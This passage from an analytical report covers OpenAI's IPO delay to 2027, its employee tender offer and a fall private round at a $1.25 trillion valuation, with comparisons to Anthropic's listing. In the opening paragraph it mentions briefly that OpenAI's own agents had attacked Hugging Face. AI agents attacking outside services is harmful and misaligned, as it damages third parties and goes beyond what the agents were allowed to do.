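Anthropic's behavior raises a harder problem for Altman. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators permanent access inside the company. Anthropic listed ten weeks later, so Amodei evidently thought a company could call for a slowdown and still sell shares soon afterward. Altman could reply that OpenAI had more to fix because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and that Amodei may have been wrong. But the danger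 Coxon described was as great for Anthropic as for OpenAI.

Safety was also a more flattering reason for the delay than losses or a disappointing price. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), Fortune's Allie Garfinkle accepts that the fears are valid but wonders whether it is easier to talk about "apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present". Altman also had a personal reason to welcome a delay. *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he had described himself as "0%" excited about running a public company, though earlier in the year he had still wanted a 2026 listing.

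Safety probably does not explain why OpenAI gave up on September. Its advisers were already recommending a delay in June, and the last practical date for a public filing passed on 8 September. Safety may well explain why a preference for 2027 became a firm "not 2026", because a fall listing was still possible when Altman spoke. OpenAI's next steps will be better evidence than anything he said in the interview. If it lists in the spring of 2027 with more powerful models and no agreement to slow down, it will be hard to believe that safety held it back.

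### The tender offer

Current and former employees could sell some shares without an IPO. In his June message, Altman told staff to expect a tender offer "very soon" at $687.69 a share, according to Newswav's *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year'*. That price is based on the $852 billion valuation, which implies about 1.24 billion shares in total. By 11 August, current and former employees had sold about 10 million shares for about $7 billion, less than 1% of the company.

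OpenAI bought the shares itself, CTech reported, citing Bloomberg. In earlier tender offers, outside investors such as SoftBank and Thrive Capital bought the shares, so the sales cost OpenAI nothing. This time OpenAI spent $7 billion, almost twice the cash it had burned in the first quarter. Companies normally record purchases of their own shares separately from running costs, so the $7 billion probably does not appear in OpenAI's cash burn figures.

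The previous sale, in October 2025, valued OpenAI at $500 billion. According to Newsio (2025), it was open to people who had held their shares for more than two years. OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, but employees sold only $6.6 billion. A person briefed on the matter said that OpenAI saw the low turnout as a sign of confidence. Those who kept their shares gained, as the price had risen by about 46% by the March round. People who sold in August missed a higher price in the fall, when investors paid roughly $1,000 a share, based on the $1.25 trillion valuation.

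Wallstreetcn's *Pre-IPO Cash-Out* (2026) wrongly dates the $6.6 billion sale to October 2024. The error may come from confusion with that month's funding round, which raised the same amount. With a $1.5 billion sale to SoftBank in November 2024, the three tender offers add up to about $15 billion.

The August sale is weak evidence that OpenAI expected to stay private, although it seemed in June to be a sign of that. Wallstreetcn, citing CNBC, writes that OpenAI had planned the sale since March, when Altman still hoped to list within the year. Employees also could not have sold shares soon after a September IPO, because their lock-up would have lasted until around March 2027, so OpenAI had reason to hold the sale whatever listing date it chose. The sale did make waiting easier, since employees who wanted to buy a house no longer depended on the IPO.

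### The fall round

Four days after Altman's interview, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks with large investors about a new private round. The investors had started the talks and were offering a valuation of about $1.2 trillion, according to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion because of its latest models and rising demand for Codex, its coding tool. One person told Bloomberg that OpenAI could use the money to delay its listing by three to six months.

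OpenAI then had to lower its expectations several times.

| Date | Money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | No amount reported | $1.2 trillion offered, at least $1.5 trillion wanted |
| First pitch, September | $30 billion sought | At least $1.4 trillion |
| Late October | $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 30 October | About $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
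| 12 November | $15 billion raised, according to CNBC | $1.25 trillion |
| 1 December | About $11 billion secured, up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |

*OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that AI shares fell during October and some investors reduced their commitments. OpenAI had set a deadline of 30 October for the funding round. It wanted to finish before Anthropic's IPO because the two companies were asking many of the same investors for money. Anthropic published its prospectus four days before the deadline, so those investors could already compare OpenAI with a rival growing much faster.

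Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, were expected to put in the most. In return, OpenAI would get the option to lease new computing capacity in the region. The largest investors may therefore have accepted a higher price for the sake of a business relationship, as Amazon may have in March. The American investment firms Founders Fund, Coatue, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to take part. Wealthy individuals would get a chance to buy later at the same valuation.

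The first $11 billion arrived on 6 November, and Deutscher wrote that up to $9 billion more could follow. Six days later CNBC reported a total of $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). On 1 December the Financial Times put the total at about $11 billion. CNBC may have counted money promised as well as money paid, a difference that had also confused reports of the March round. If so, investors had promised another $4 billion by mid-November but had not yet paid it.

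By 1 December OpenAI had given investors more time to commit. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the Financial Times report, which cited six people familiar with the fundraising. A financial adviser said that not one wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that others complained that OpenAI disclosed too little about its finances and was using up cash too quickly. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's IPO.

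Investors seem to have changed their minds in about ten weeks. In September they approached OpenAI and offered to invest at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but by December OpenAI could not raise $20 billion at almost the same valuation. In between, investors learned that its annualized revenue was $50 billion rather than $70 billion, and AI shares fell. The September offer was part of early talks and not a commitment, so it may never have been as good as it sounded. Still, OpenAI might have raised more if it had accepted that valuation at once instead of asking for at least $1.4 trillion.

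"Serious trouble" seems too strong, though. Although AI shares were generally falling, OpenAI sold these shares for over 40% more than in March, and it reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The Financial Times wrote in its own commentary, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), that it was "too soon to say OpenAI has missed its window" to lead the industry. Anthropic's shares have also since risen well above their offer price, which may make OpenAI's look cheaper. The round was still open in early December, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company expected to list in the first half of 2027.

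### How the private money compares with an IPO

The fall round was much smaller than an IPO would probably have been. OpenAI had considered raising $60 billion, and Anthropic received about $79 billion in November. At OpenAI's expected cash burn of $45 billion for 2026, $11 billion would last about three months and $20 billion a little over five. That is close to the length of the delay Bloomberg's source had mentioned.

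OpenAI was also still receiving money from its March funding round. Between July and early November it took in $21.3 billion from Amazon, $20 billion from SoftBank and the first $11 billion of the new round. These payments total more than $52 billion, not counting any from Nvidia. That is close to the $60 billion OpenAI might have raised in an IPO, although Amazon and SoftBank would have paid for their shares whether or not it listed, so the IPO money would have come on top of theirs. Still, the payments show why Altman could say that OpenAI felt no pressure.

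An IPO might not have been slower than the private round. OpenAI received the round's first money 52 days after the Financial Times reported the talks, and the round was still incomplete after 77 days. Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after it published its prospectus, and an IPO brings in nearly all its money at once. Anthropic had spent almost five months on the confidential stage before that, but OpenAI had already submitted its draft by early June. If the SEC's review had gone normally, OpenAI could have been ready to file publicly by October.

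Private investors paid OpenAI a good price. It gave up about 0.9% of the company for $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and would have given up 1.1% at $1 trillion. But a small sale needs only the few investors who value the company most highly, and OpenAI had run short of them before it reached $20 billion. To sell $60 billion of shares, it would have needed many more buyers, probably at a lower price. Some of those who refused in the fall might buy listed shares, because they could sell them the next day, while a private investor may have to wait until months after the IPO.

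OpenAI also avoided publishing its accounts, but it gained less from this than it might have hoped because its revenue, losses and cash forecasts leaked within weeks, often in forms that reporters and investors misunderstood. A prospectus would probably have prevented the confusion over $50 billion and $70 billion. Staying private did keep other information secret, such as the terms of the computing contracts and how much business customers increase their spending each year. Investors who declined to buy complained about this kind of secrecy.

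The fall round has also made the listing harder to price. In June Altman refused to list below $1 trillion, but the newest shareholders bought in at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and will want a profit. If they hold preferred shares like SoftBank's, an IPO would also end their protection against losses. The private money has given OpenAI more time, but these shareholders now have a reason to oppose an IPO at the $1 trillion it originally wanted.
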